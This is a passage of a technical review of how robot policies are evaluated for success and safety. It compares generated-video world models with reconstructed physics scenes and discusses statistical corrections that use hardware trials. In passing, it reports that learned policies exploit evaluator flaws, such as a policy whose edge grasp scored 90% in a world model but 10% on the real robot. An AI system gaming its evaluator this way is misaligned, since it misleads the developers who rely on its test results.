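2. Gemini 2.5 Pro acts as a critic and discards most of the easy cases. A scenario stays only if it contains a hazard, such as a knife or a full glass, and if the robot needs both the image and the request to work out what is safe. It must also be ambiguous which object to take, where to put it or how to handle it, or a person must be within reach.
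3. As in the team's other edited scenes, an image generator adds the hazard to the overhead picture and Veo 2 fills in the other camera views.
4. The policy runs in closed loop from these images, and people check the video for unsafe behaviour.
5. The team rebuilds selected scenes with props and runs the policy on the real robot.

The team left out requests that are dangerous whatever the policy does, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A filter can refuse those without a rollout.

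In one scenario, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was in the scene. The gripper went for the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot had to close a laptop and did so without first moving a pair of scissors that could break the screen. The policy had done best in the ordinary tests, and it behaved just as unsafely with the props.

Some of the predicted hazards are real, and the team found them without putting anyone's hand at risk. But in both cases the danger came from the action the policy chose. The video model only had to show the arm going where the policy sent it, which world models do fairly well. It did not have to predict whether the screen would crack, because a person can infer that risk from the closing lid. These cases are therefore weak evidence that the model could predict damage from gripping something too hard.

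The two cases also can't show how many hazards the model misses or how many of its alarms are false. Suppose a team tests 200 edited scenes in the model, and the video shows unsafe behaviour in 20. The team then rebuilds all 200 with real props and finds unsafe behaviour in 15 of the 20 flagged scenes and in 15 of the 180 that looked safe. Three-quarters of the alarms were correct, but the model missed half of the hazards. A team that rebuilt only the flagged scenes would not find the 15 missed hazards.

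### Crashes that driving models miss

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) directly measured how often world models for self-driving cars miss accidents. It took 100 dashcam recordings that end in a crash involving the camera car, and gave each model a single frame from about half a second before impact, plus the path the car really took. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, showed a crash in 9 and 12 of the 100 cases, respectively. Often the generated car slowed down or stopped, contrary to the path it was given, or the gap to the other vehicle never closed. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

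The paper blames survivorship bias. Drivers usually brake in time, so when a driving dataset includes a dangerous moment, it nearly always ends safely. A new model that also trained on 6,194 crash clips, with extra weight on other road users, showed the crash in 86 of the 100 cases. It invented a crash in 8% of 50 safe clips from the same collection of accident videos, so it had not simply learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes. (With only 50 clips, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 19%.)

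This is optimism bias again, and a robot evaluator trained mostly on successful demonstrations could have a similar bias. The problem might be worse for a robot arm, because a gripper grazing a finger is much harder to see than a car crash.

### Predictions from one edited image

Predictive red teaming began with a simpler method that generates no video at all. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edited the first image of ordinary attempts to change one thing, such as the lighting or the height of the table. They then measured how far each edited image was from familiar ones in the policy's internal representation. An image counts as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold, and the predicted success rate is

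R = 1 − α

where α is the share of edited images that are anomalies. The threshold comes from the policy's known performance. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions, so the threshold is set where about 35% of ordinary images exceed it. If 90 of 100 images with a different table height exceed the same threshold, the prediction for that height is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the method with over 500 robot trials covering 12 changes. Predicted and real success rates had a rank correlation of 0.8 and an average error of 10 percentage points for one policy, and 0.7 and 19 points for the other. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

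The method needs few resources and is fairly accurate, but it predicts whether a policy will fail at its task, not whether it will cause harm. A policy can complete its task while passing the arm within a centimetre of someone's face, or fail by harmlessly stopping. The result with the person standing nearby shows that the policy could still grasp objects, but not that it kept its distance from the person. Veo's rollouts can show what the arm does, but neither method can detect a change that leaves the images the same, such as a heavier object.

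### WorldEval's collapsed video

WorldEval makes the stronger claim that its world model can serve as a safety detector for new policies. The evidence is one example, in which the policy DexVLA suddenly raised both of the real robot's arms straight up. When Li, Zhu and colleagues gave the corresponding latent actions to the world model, the video broke up into a mosaic. They suggest that the policy had learned these latent actions poorly, so the world model could not interpret them.

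If so, the mosaic, like the unusable video that WorldEval generated for an early DexVLA checkpoint, indicates unfamiliar input rather than danger. A policy that reaches smoothly for a block beside someone's hand could still produce a clear video.

Other studies have tested how well unfamiliarity works as a warning sign. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) included a detector that needs no examples of failure and flags whatever looks unusual. It caught 39% of hazardous actions and raised false alarms on 11% of safe ones. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested UNISafe, a safety filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in a task with a vase after conditions changed, but it intervened so often that the robot stalled and frequently did not finish.

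### Checking an action before the robot takes it

WAtcher's own detector learns from examples of harm. Before the robot carries out an action chunk, the system generates low-resolution images of the likely result. A small network called Safe-Guard then scores the risk from those images, the current camera views, the robot's state and the commands. If the score is too high, the robot backs off and plans again.

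Shan and colleagues made the training data much as CureWM does, by altering expert demonstrations, running the altered versions and recording what happened. This produced 25,434 examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous. Hazards included hitting the table, dropping an object and touching a person's hand with a knife.

The generated images raised balanced accuracy by 7.9 points for dropped and slipping objects, but by only 2.6 points for unintended contacts. The commands alone reveal most collisions, because they specify where the arm will go. Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy fell from 92.1% to 75.9% on four tasks that it had not trained on.

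In tests on a real arm with three kinds of staged hazard, Safe-Guard reduced the number of runs with an accident from 43 of 60 to 6. A version without generated images reduced it to 13. Safe-Guard raised three false alarms in 60 runs with no obstacle. It first had to be adapted with 258 examples from the real robot.

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) predicts, just before the gripper closes, whether a grasp will fail. Its model predicts a compressed representation of the camera images, and a simple classifier trained on roughly 250 labelled attempts per task uses that representation to predict the outcome. In 50 live attempts per task, the share of failed grasps it caught ranged from 76% for towels to 100% for boxes. These figures measure a skill that damage prediction needs, but they don't measure damage prediction itself, because a missed grasp is usually harmless.

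Both systems start from real images and predict only about a second ahead. A policy evaluator has to predict accidents after many rounds of generated video, so it would probably do worse.

### Forces and slips

Touch sensors can supply some of what cameras miss. In *FeelWorld*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict images, contact and slipping together. An otherwise similar model without touch had 43% more image error around the moment of contact than in free space. Slips made up 0.93% of the test data, so a model that never predicted one would be more than 99% accurate. FeelWorld detected 85.2% of the slipping frames, and 81.7% of the frames it flagged were slips.

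The robot grasped fragile chips successfully in 82.5% of 40 trials when the model planned its actions, compared with 40% for the vision-only model. These success rates don't distinguish crushed chips from dropped ones.

Predicting the force itself is harder. In *Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting* (Ma, 2026), a simulated arm lifts boxes without exceeding 8 newtons. The average error in predicted peak force was 2.57 newtons from vision and 0.45 with touch. However, assuming the current peak would continue was just as accurate as the version with touch.

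Ma also calculated safety margins that should have covered the true force and height in 90% of episodes. The margins met that target for familiar boxes but covered only 56% to 69% of episodes when the boxes' shape, weight or friction changed. The force margins were 6.9 to 8.7 newtons, about as large as the force limit, so even a light predicted grip could not be called safe with confidence.

To predict whether something breaks, an evaluator needs to know each object's strength as well as the exact force on it, because 8 newtons might crush a crisp and leave a mug unharmed. Some newer models could at least provide the force signal during a policy test. *ViTacWorld* (2026) generates matching images and touch readings and evaluates policies with them. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, can add touch to a 3D model that runs policies.

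The table gives each system's recall (the share of real events it predicts) and false alarm rate. FeelWorld's false alarm rate is calculated from its recall and precision.

| System | Event | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model trained on crashes | Crash within half a second | 86% | 8% |
| Safe-Guard, 1,352 new examples | Contact, drop or other hazard | 92.5% | 8.1% |
| Safe-Guard, policy's own actions in simulation | Contact, drop or other hazard | 82.0% | 5.3% |
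| ContactGuard, cup | Failed grasp | 88% | 8% |
| ContactGuard, box | Failed grasp | 100% | 25% |
| ContactGuard, pencil | Failed grasp | 86% | 11% |
| FeelWorld | Slip, per frame | 85.2% | 0.2% |

Safe-Guard's recall was about ten points lower on actions a policy chose, the ones an evaluator has to judge. None of these rates covers spills. WorldOracle's pouring task includes attempts that leave water on the table, but its outcome score does not separate missed spills from falsely predicted ones.

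### What 300 safe rollouts establish

Suppose a policy completes 300 rollouts in a world model without an accident. If the true chance of an accident is p per rollout, the probability of seeing none in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, the limit is 1%, assuming the model shows every accident that would really happen. If it shows only a share s of them, the limit rises to about 3/(ns).

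| Share of real accidents shown | Limit after 300 safe rollouts | Safe rollouts needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 9%, as for Vista | 11% | 3,300 |

The share s is also uncertain, and measuring it requires real accidents. If a model reproduces 10 out of 20 staged accidents, s could plausibly be as low as 30%, which raises the limit from 2% to 3.3%. The share may also differ between hazards. A model that never shows glass breaking has s = 0 for broken glass, so no number of rollouts can put a limit on how often the policy will break glass.

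False alarms make a small accident rate hard to detect. If the error rates on Safe-Guard's 1,352 examples held for whole rollouts, a policy that never causes an accident would set off about 24 alarms in 300 rollouts, and one that causes an accident in 1% of rollouts would set off about 27. Chance alone typically moves the count by about five, so someone would have to check each alarm.

False alarms are manageable when the aim is to find hazards, because checking one takes only a session with props, while a confirmed alarm reveals a fault that the developer can fix. The Veo tests support using a world model to find hazards, but neither they nor WorldEval's single example justifies declaring a policy safe because the search found none.

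Even the 1% limit would be a poor safety guarantee, because a robot that makes 500 attempts a day could still have five accidents daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 accident-free rollouts in a perfect model, from starting scenes that match the robot's real work. With an imperfect model, developers would also have to stage enough real accidents to measure how many the model misses, though they hoped to avoid staging accidents by using a model.

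## Reconstructed physics scenes compared with generated video

A tester can rebuild a real scene inside a physics simulator and run the policy there instead of in generated video. Researchers call this real-to-sim reconstruction. Matching a simulator to a real scene could take months of expert work, but newer software can do much of it from a video or even a photograph.

### Rebuilding a scene

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, describe a procedure for a robot arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist.

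1. The user films the scene for two to five minutes, moving slowly past every visible surface, and films the robot separately. A printed calibration board in the shot gives the scale and orientation.
2. Software works out where the camera was in each frame. It then fits a Gaussian splat, which represents the scene as a large number of small, soft-edged coloured discs in 3D space.
3. The program derives a mesh from the splat. A mesh is a surface made of connected triangles, and the physics engine uses it to detect collisions.
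4. The user photographs each movable object. A generative model called TRELLIS turns one or a few photos into a complete 3D shape, including sides that the camera missed.
5. The physics engine supplies default friction settings, and the user can estimate each object's mass.
6. The program attaches the robot's discs to the parts of the arm they belong to. When a part rotates by R and shifts by t, a disc at position p moves to Rp + t, so the drawn arm follows the simulated joints.
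7. The user arranges everything in an editor and defines success, for example as the block being inside the bowl.

To draw a pixel, the renderer blends the discs along that line of sight from front to back:

colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is a disc's colour and α is its opacity. Fitting adjusts each disc's position, orientation, size, colour and opacity to reduce the squared difference between the rendered and real frames. Because the discs are in 3D, the program can draw the scene from any viewpoint, including that of a moving wrist camera.

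Reconstructing a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. Several details are still guesses, such as the back of each object, its mass and its friction.

### SIMPLER's matched images

SIMPLER, the 2024 simulator by Li and colleagues, pastes a photograph behind the simulated arm and objects. The photograph cannot change when the camera moves, so SIMPLER cannot test policies that use a wrist camera.

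SIMPLER's success rates for six checkpoints correlated with those on Google's real robot, with an average r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056 across three kinds of task (picking up a can, moving one object near another, and using drawers). Scoring the same checkpoints by how closely they predicted recorded actions gave an r of only 0.308. However, three of the six checkpoints are easy to rank because they came from the beginning, 15% point and end of training for the same policy, RT-1.

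Li and colleagues also found that wrong settings for the simulated arm's stiffness and damping raised MMRV on the can task from 0.031 to between 0.070 and 0.100. Changing the can's mass, the gripper's friction or the friction in the drawer joints altered success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well.

Appearance had a larger effect on some policies. Octo-Base, an open robot policy, never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions. RT-1-X, another policy, was less sensitive. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies, so the simulator had correctly predicted a weakness before anyone had tested for it on the robot.

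Matching only part of the simulated image to the real scene can give worse results than matching none of it. In a drawer test with three policies, MMRV (lower is better) was 0.087 with no matching, 0.142 with a real background and drawer but an unadjusted arm, and 0.050 with all three matched. Li and colleagues suspect that the policies react badly to inconsistencies within the image.

### Training the policy to accept simulated images

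Splats look much more realistic than SIMPLER's composite images, but Jain and colleagues found that the original policies still did not rank reliably in PolaRiS. To fix this, they trained each policy a little further on a mixture of 90% real recordings and 10% simulated ones. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 scenes not used in the tests. The extra training took under 25 minutes per policy. Training for too long made the agreement between simulated and real results worse.

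They then compared five VLA checkpoints on six tasks at two universities, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per checkpoint on each task. Scores measured progress through each task. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged r = 0.9, and the lowest for any task was 0.81.

The extra training means the tester evaluates a modified copy of the policy. It also requires the policy's weights and suitable real training data, which an outside tester may not have.

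Jain and colleagues attribute the original mismatch mainly to the images. In one test, the policy received real images while the real arm copied the simulated arm's movements, and its performance did not fall. This shows that the arm's simulated motion was good enough, but it doesn't test simulated grasps because the objects were real. In another test, the policy received simulated images while the simulated arm copied the real one, and performance fell by about 25%. That test used simulated objects, and the simulator determined whether each attempt succeeded, so some of the drop could have come from inaccurate contact or object shapes.

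### Automatic reconstruction

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds scenes from existing recordings, so nobody has to visit the original laboratory. It finds the camera's position by rendering the robot at its recorded joint angles and adjusting the view until the rendering matches the video. Models then generate the objects' 3D shapes, estimate their depth and physical properties, and fill in the background behind them. The robot arm's known size is used to set the scale.

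The benchmark has about 100 scenes and six policies. People's preferences in 8,749 comparisons and a vision-language model's scores ranked the policies in the same order, but both were based on simulated attempts. The check against a real robot covered only three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on the robot, and the third failed in both.

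All the policies scored much higher in SIMPLER's four scenes than in RobotArena ∞'s 70 scenes from the same dataset. Jangir and colleagues suggest that SIMPLER overestimates the policies because it has so few scenes. Reconstruction errors could also have made RobotArena ∞'s automatically reconstructed scenes harder than the real ones. Only real trials could show which explanation is right.

Systems from 2026 need less manual work than PolaRiS. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a scene from one video in about five minutes per object, and can include drawers and cabinets with moving parts. They tested five types of policy on seven tasks without extra training in simulation, and report an average r of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. The three hardest tasks had only three policies each, so a high r on any one of them means little, but chance is unlikely to explain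 a high average over all seven.

*SceneRig* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a scene from only one image. Software first places the objects and lets them settle under simulated gravity. An AI agent then compares the result with the photograph and chooses which object to move, turn or resize. A separate tool calculates how much to change it, simulates the change and rejects it if the object topples or drifts. When the agent chose the amounts itself, without the tool, the share of recorded demonstrations that worked when replayed in the scenes fell from 80% to 44%.

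*WorldComposer* (2026) tests policies in scenes that resemble the real ones without copying them exactly. The table shows how each system was checked against real robots. SIMPLER and SimFoundry average r over tasks, while SceneRig pools all its policy–task pairs, so their r values are not strictly comparable.

| System | Source of the scene | Policies | Tasks | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
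| SIMPLER, Google robot | Manual assembly | 6 | 3 kinds | r = 0.924, MMRV = 0.056 |
| PolaRiS | Video scans and object photos | 5 | 6 | r = 0.9 |
| RobotArena ∞ | Recorded demonstrations | 3 | 1 | Same two policies succeeded |
| WorldComposer | Similar scenes | 4 | 3 | r = 0.91 |
| SimFoundry | One video | 5 types | 7 | r = 0.911, MMRV = 0.018 |
| SceneRig | One image with measured depth | 2 | 5 | r = 0.92, MMRV = 0.04 |

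*Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), from the 3D world model company World Labs, describes the company's system for capturing a robot, its sensors, the objects and task demonstrations, and reconstructing them as an interactive simulation. World Labs reports that the simulation predicts which policies do better on hardware and where they fail, and that policies trained only in simulation work on several real robots. Ranawaka and colleagues had reported much the same combination a month earlier, though World Labs calls its own a first. One policy that Ranawaka's team trained only in simulation put a real pot on a stove 99% of the time.

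### Correct totals and wrong attempts

Luo and colleagues also compared individual attempts in their test of SceneRig, by rebuilding the starting scene of each real attempt in simulation and running the same policy there. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 33 of 50 attempts both on the robot and in simulation, but the outcomes matched in only 36 scenes. Of the other 14, the policy succeeded only in simulation in seven and only on the robot in seven.

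Two unrelated sets of outcomes, each with a 66% success rate, would match 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time, so 72% agreement is a modest improvement on chance. Even a perfect simulator might not reach 100%, because the policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same start. Each scene had only one real attempt, so the highest achievable agreement is unknown.

Across both policies, 69% of outcomes matched in SceneRig's scenes and 54% in SimFoundry's. The comparison probably handicaps SimFoundry, which normally works from a video but received a single image with depth measurements. SimFoundry's comparison with PolaRiS has a similar problem, because Ranawaka and colleagues left out the extra training PolaRiS depends on. They found that PolaRiS's average r was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's. The developers of the newer system ran the test in both cases.

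### The same policies in both kinds of evaluator

To compare PolaRiS directly with generated video, Jain and colleagues ran the same policies in Ctrl-World and had people score the rollouts. Ctrl-World often hallucinated when the robot handled objects, and it clearly misranked some policies, with an MMRV of 0.22.

This is good evidence that physics scenes were the better choice for these tasks in late 2025. Ctrl-World had trained on recordings of the same type of arm, so the robot was familiar. But Jain and colleagues developed PolaRiS, trained the policies to suit it and chose tasks with rigid objects, which physics engines handle best. Video models have also improved since then.

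Later results don't clearly favor either approach. PolaRiS's scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and those of *RoboWorld*, a video model, have a correlation of 0.989. The two evaluations used different starting scenes and partly different policies, and with so few policies the difference between the correlations is not meaningful. Several benchmarks have run policies in both a simulator and a video model, but they treated the simulator as correct, so they cannot show which is closer to a real robot.

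PolaRiS reached 0.98 using six scenes that it did not copy from RoboArena. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a large simulation benchmark, results on picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 RoboArena attempts at similar tasks. A developer may therefore not need a replica of a real room to find out which policy is generally best, though a replica is more useful for predicting how a policy will do in one particular kitchen.

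### Costs and typical errors

| | Reconstructed physics scene | Generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a scene | Under 20 minutes of work in PolaRiS, less with automatic systems | One real or edited image per camera |
| Computing per rollout | Often faster than real time | Often slower than real time |
| Contact | Computed from shape, mass and friction | Learned from recordings |
| Cloth and liquids | Possible, but most of these systems leave them out | Possible if the recordings include them |
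| New objects | Each needs a 3D model | An image editor can add them |
| Repeatability | Tester can change one property and fix the rest | Tester can fix the first image, but not mass or friction |
| Scoring | Exact positions, checked by a program | A judge interprets the video |
| Common error | Too many failures, if the images look unfamiliar | Too many successes, if the training data has few failures |

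A physics scene is more efficient than generated video when the tester uses it many times, such as for thousands of rollouts in one kitchen, because each rollout takes much less computing time. SIMPLER runs seven times faster than real time on a consumer graphics card, so it simulates 30 seconds of robot time in about four seconds, not counting the policy's own computation. RoboWorld needs about 86 seconds of H100 time for the same length, including the policy.

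The advantage can reverse when there are many scenes. Rebuilding 500 scenes with PolaRiS, at 20 minutes of work and 30 minutes of processing each, would take about 167 hours of human time and 250 hours on a consumer GPU. RoboWorld ran eight policies in about 500 scenes each using 100 H100 hours, without reconstructing any scenes. Someone first has to train the video model, but can then use it for any number of scenes. Automatic reconstruction from single images could remove most of the human work of rebuilding scenes.

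Exact positions make scoring easier, but a person still has to define success for each task. A program that only checks whether the block is inside the bowl will not detect that the robot knocked over a glass on the way.

A physics engine can use the wrong friction, but it does not make an object appear halfway through a rollout. Reconstruction can introduce a similar error before the rollout starts. Luo and colleagues show a SimFoundry scene in which an apple and a plate became one solid object, so the robot lifted both. Other SimFoundry scenes contained objects that were not in the photograph. These errors are easier to deal with than hallucinations in generated video because they are the same in every rollout. Someone can inspect the scene once, separate the apple from the plate and rerun the test. A video model can make a new mistake in any rollout, so finding no errors in one rollout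 is only weak evidence that the next will have none.

A repeated mistake is also more dangerous if nobody finds it. If the simulated friction is too high, every policy's score will include grasps that would slip on the real robot. Policies can also exploit such mistakes. Kadian and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, noted that navigation policies trained in simulation may take advantage of the simulator's imperfections.

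Physics scenes err in a less consistent direction than the table suggests. Unfamiliar images tend to lower success, as they did for Octo-Base, and π0.5 succeeded 27 times in SimFoundry's reconstructions compared with 33 times on the real robot. But SceneRig's total matched the real one exactly, and WorldComposer's success rates were close to the real ones. Errors in mass, shape and friction can raise or lower the estimate.

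Neither approach is reliable yet for soft or tight-fitting objects. SceneRig treats every object as one rigid piece, so a towel would not bend and a drawer would not open. Jain and colleagues list soft objects and complex contact among what current simulators handle poorly, and Jangir and colleagues give the example of plugging in a charger. Video models can generate video of towels and poured water, but the outcome is often wrong.

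### Combining learned motion with a 3D scene

Some systems use a learned model only for the part of the scene that is hard to simulate. 3D World Simulator, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, learns how objects move inside a marked-out workspace. The surrounding room comes from a scan, and the robot arms come from a model of their joints.

Five stereo cameras, two of them on the robot's wrists, record the workspace as a cloud of coloured points. An encoder groups these points into a grid of small cubes, called voxels, and compresses the grid. A second network predicts the next grid from the recent grids and the robot's action, without the repeated denoising that most video models use. A decoder then turns the grid into thousands of particles, which the renderer draws as soft-edged blobs, much as in Gaussian splatting. The system runs at more than 50 frames per second on an RTX 5090, a consumer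 graphics card.

All the camera views come from the same particles, so a block cannot be in the gripper in one view and on the table in another. The system needs no estimates of friction or stiffness, which makes it suitable for cloth. It doesn't track which particle belongs to which object from one moment to the next. Wang, Chou and colleagues left this tracking out because hands often hide the objects and cloth changes shape, but without it nothing in the design prevents an object from shrinking, splitting or disappearing. They warn users of their online demonstration that the cloth will look strange if the arms move somewhere the training data never covered.

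For policy evaluation, selected rollouts show one success and one failure each for pushing a T-shaped block and folding a towel, and two policies inserting a plug from the same starting position. These examples show that the model can generate both successes and failures, but not how often its outcomes match a real robot's.

OmniDreams, a system for self-driving cars, uses a driving simulator for the traffic and physics and a learned model to generate the camera images. If a generated image left out a pedestrian, the driving policy might fail to brake, but the simulator would still have the pedestrian's position and could record the collision. With a model that generates only video, the pedestrian would be missing entirely, and a judge scoring the video would see an empty road.

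## Combining model scores with hardware trials

A world model's predicted success rate can be wrong, but a tester can measure the error by running the policy on a robot. If the policy tends to succeed and fail in the same scenes in the model as on the robot, a few real trials can correct a large number of generated ones, and the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the real trials alone.

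### Adding a measured correction

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. The method can be used to evaluate a robot policy.

1. Draw starting scenes at random from the conditions the robot will face, and photograph them.
2. Run the policy in the world model from N of these scenes and average the scores f.
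3. In n other scenes, run the policy both in the model and on the robot, where its real score is Y.
4. Add the average real-minus-model difference to the model's average.

estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose 1,000 model rollouts average 0.72, and 50 paired trials average 0.60 on the robot and 0.70 in the model. The estimate is 0.72 + (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.62. Like a doubly robust estimator, this method starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with real data. The correction also accounts for the judge's errors on generated video, provided someone scores the real trials accurately.

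The squared standard error is Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N. If the real and model verdicts agree in 85% of scenes, Y − f is 0 in those scenes and 1 or −1 in the rest. The variance of Y − f is then 0.15 − 0.10² = 0.14, and the squared standard error is 0.14/50 + 0.20/1,000 = 0.0030. A single real trial has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the combined estimate is as precise as 0.24/0.0030 = 80 real trials alone. With unlimited model rollouts, it would be as precise as about 86.

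The combined estimate has a 95% interval of 51% to 73%, compared with 46% to 74% from the 50 real trials alone. The interval from the model's score alone, 69% to 75%, is much narrower but does not account for the model's bias.

Running 30 fewer trials at three minutes each saves an hour and a half of supervised robot time. The 1,050 model rollouts take about 25 processor hours at RoboWorld's speed. The saving is modest, but it may be worthwhile for a laboratory with one busy robot.

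### Agreement on individual attempts

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement. The last column uses a tuned version of the method, which multiplies the model's scores by a weight between 0 and 1 so that uninformative scores count for less. The figures in that column assume that the tester knows the best weight.

| Scenes in which verdicts agree | Value of 50 paired trials | Value with the best weight |
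|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 real trials | 129 |
| 85% | 80 | 92 |
| 80% | 60 | 73 |
| 75% | 48 | 63 |
| 70% | 40 | 57 |

At 75% agreement or below, the untuned method is worse than ignoring the model. Some models could plausibly reach 85%, since *World-VLA-Loop* reports an average "reward alignment" of 87.25%. But in SceneRig's physics scenes, π0.5's outcomes matched those on the real robot in only 36 of 50 cases (72%). At that rate, 50 paired trials would be equivalent to about 40 hardware trials alone without tuning, and about 58 with the best weight.

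A high correlation across policies does not guarantee that the model and the robot agree on individual scenes. A model could give every policy exactly the right success rate, and so have a correlation of 1, while picking the successful scenes at random. For a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, its predictions would match the robot's results in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of scenes, and 50 paired trials would be about as informative as 24 real ones.

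Even a perfect world model couldn't predict the result of each hardware trial if the policy's success depended on chance rather than on the scene. Averaging several model rollouts from each scene reduces the noise that the model adds, but it can't predict the chance variation in the hardware trials.

*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on both policy success rates and individual attempts. The team ran seven versions of π0.5 on table-clearing tasks, with 36 or 37 matched starting scenes each, and people scored the rollouts. Success rates in the generated rollouts had a correlation of 0.929 with the real ones. However, of the real attempts with no failure, only 53% had a matching generated attempt that also had none. The correlation also pools each policy's success rates for choosing the right object, lifting it and placing it. Placing is much harder than choosing,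 so part of the correlation comes from predicting which step is hard.

The tuned method has to estimate its weight from the same few real trials. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when this costs more than it gains. For normally distributed scores, the correlation between real and model scores must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 trials and 0.24 for 20. Using the same trials to choose the weight and calculate the interval can also make the interval too narrow. Splitting the trials in half avoids this, but raises the two thresholds to 0.21 and 0.35. (Success and failure are not normally distributed, so these are rough guides.)

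### A test with a physics simulator

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their system, SureSim, uses a physics simulator, though they name video world models as a next step. They tested two policies: a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and π0 fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box. The test set had about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and they used software to make a 3D model of each from one photo.

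Attempts could earn partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. To reduce noise, Badithela and colleagues matched the random seeds and averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real starting position. They repeatedly drew 60 paired results from their data and calculated 90% confidence intervals, with up to 700 extra simulated results for the diffusion policy and 2,100 for π0.

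| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Hardware saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the average interval width fell from 0.187 to 0.16. A 25% saving in real trials means that 60 paired results are about as informative as 80 real ones, although a calculation from the variances alone gives about 115. The difference probably arises because SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials and don't assume that averages are normally distributed, which makes them wider. Each of the diffusion policy's 60 results was an average over five starting positions, so the test still needed 300 physical attempts.

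In the last row, π0's real scores averaged 0.983, which left almost no failures for the simulator to predict, so its errors added more noise than its predictions removed. This is a serious limitation for developers who want to show that a nearly finished policy is reliable.

The number of extra simulations matters too. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) tested SureSim with 30 pairs and only 20 extra simulations, and found limited benefit. With 3,200 extra simulations, SureSim did better than using real trials alone.

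### When the correction is wrong

The paired scenes and the extra scenes must both come from the distribution the tester cares about. Suppose the model is 10 points too optimistic on tidy tables and 30 points too optimistic on cluttered ones, and half the scenes are cluttered. If the tester runs all the paired trials on tidy tables, the estimate will be 10 points too high, and its confidence interval will not account for this error.

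SureSim's own test shows how this can happen. Its extra simulated objects came from a public collection, not from the 120 real objects. π0's simulated scores averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. Adding the real-minus-simulated difference of 0.005 to the second average gives an estimate of about 0.78, below the real average of 0.825. That estimate is right only if the extra objects represent what the robot will handle.

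A correction also applies to only one policy. For the policy that learned to exploit the edge grasp, the correction before training is 57.5 − 61.5 = −4 points. Adding that to its model score of 90% after training gives 86%, but the real success rate is 10%, so the tester has to run new paired trials for each new checkpoint.

Changing the world model or the judge also requires a new correction. If developers fine-tune the world model on the paired trials, it may become accurate on those scenes without improving elsewhere. The difference between model and hardware scores measured on those trials will then understate the difference on other scenes.

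*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses results from simulators or earlier policies to train a network that predicts a trial's outcome from information about the starting scene. It then corrects the network's predictions with new trials of the current policy. In a driving test with results from five earlier policies, this cut the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, equivalent to having 1.6 times as many trials. The driving outcomes came from a simulator that stood in for the real world.

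Another test used a real arm that stacks blocks. The network learned from 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy and 100 real attempts. It made predictions for 200 photographs of starting scenes from which the robot made no attempt. This reduced the variance without matching any simulated scene to a real one.

### Estimates of the model's own uncertainty

Testers could use real trials more efficiently if they knew which generated rollouts were likely to be wrong. One signal, which MOPO and MOReL use during policy training, is disagreement between several copies of the world model. The survey *World Models* describes strong disagreement as a sign that the models are extrapolating beyond their data.

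Disagreement between copies of a model can fail to indicate prediction error when a tester most needs it to. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared five copies of a model trained from different random starts. The correlation between their disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for actions like those of a task policy, but 0.027 for random actions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts a robot's motion 100 steps ahead. Ranges that should have contained the true value 68% of the time did so only 15% of the time, even though the copies were fully separate.

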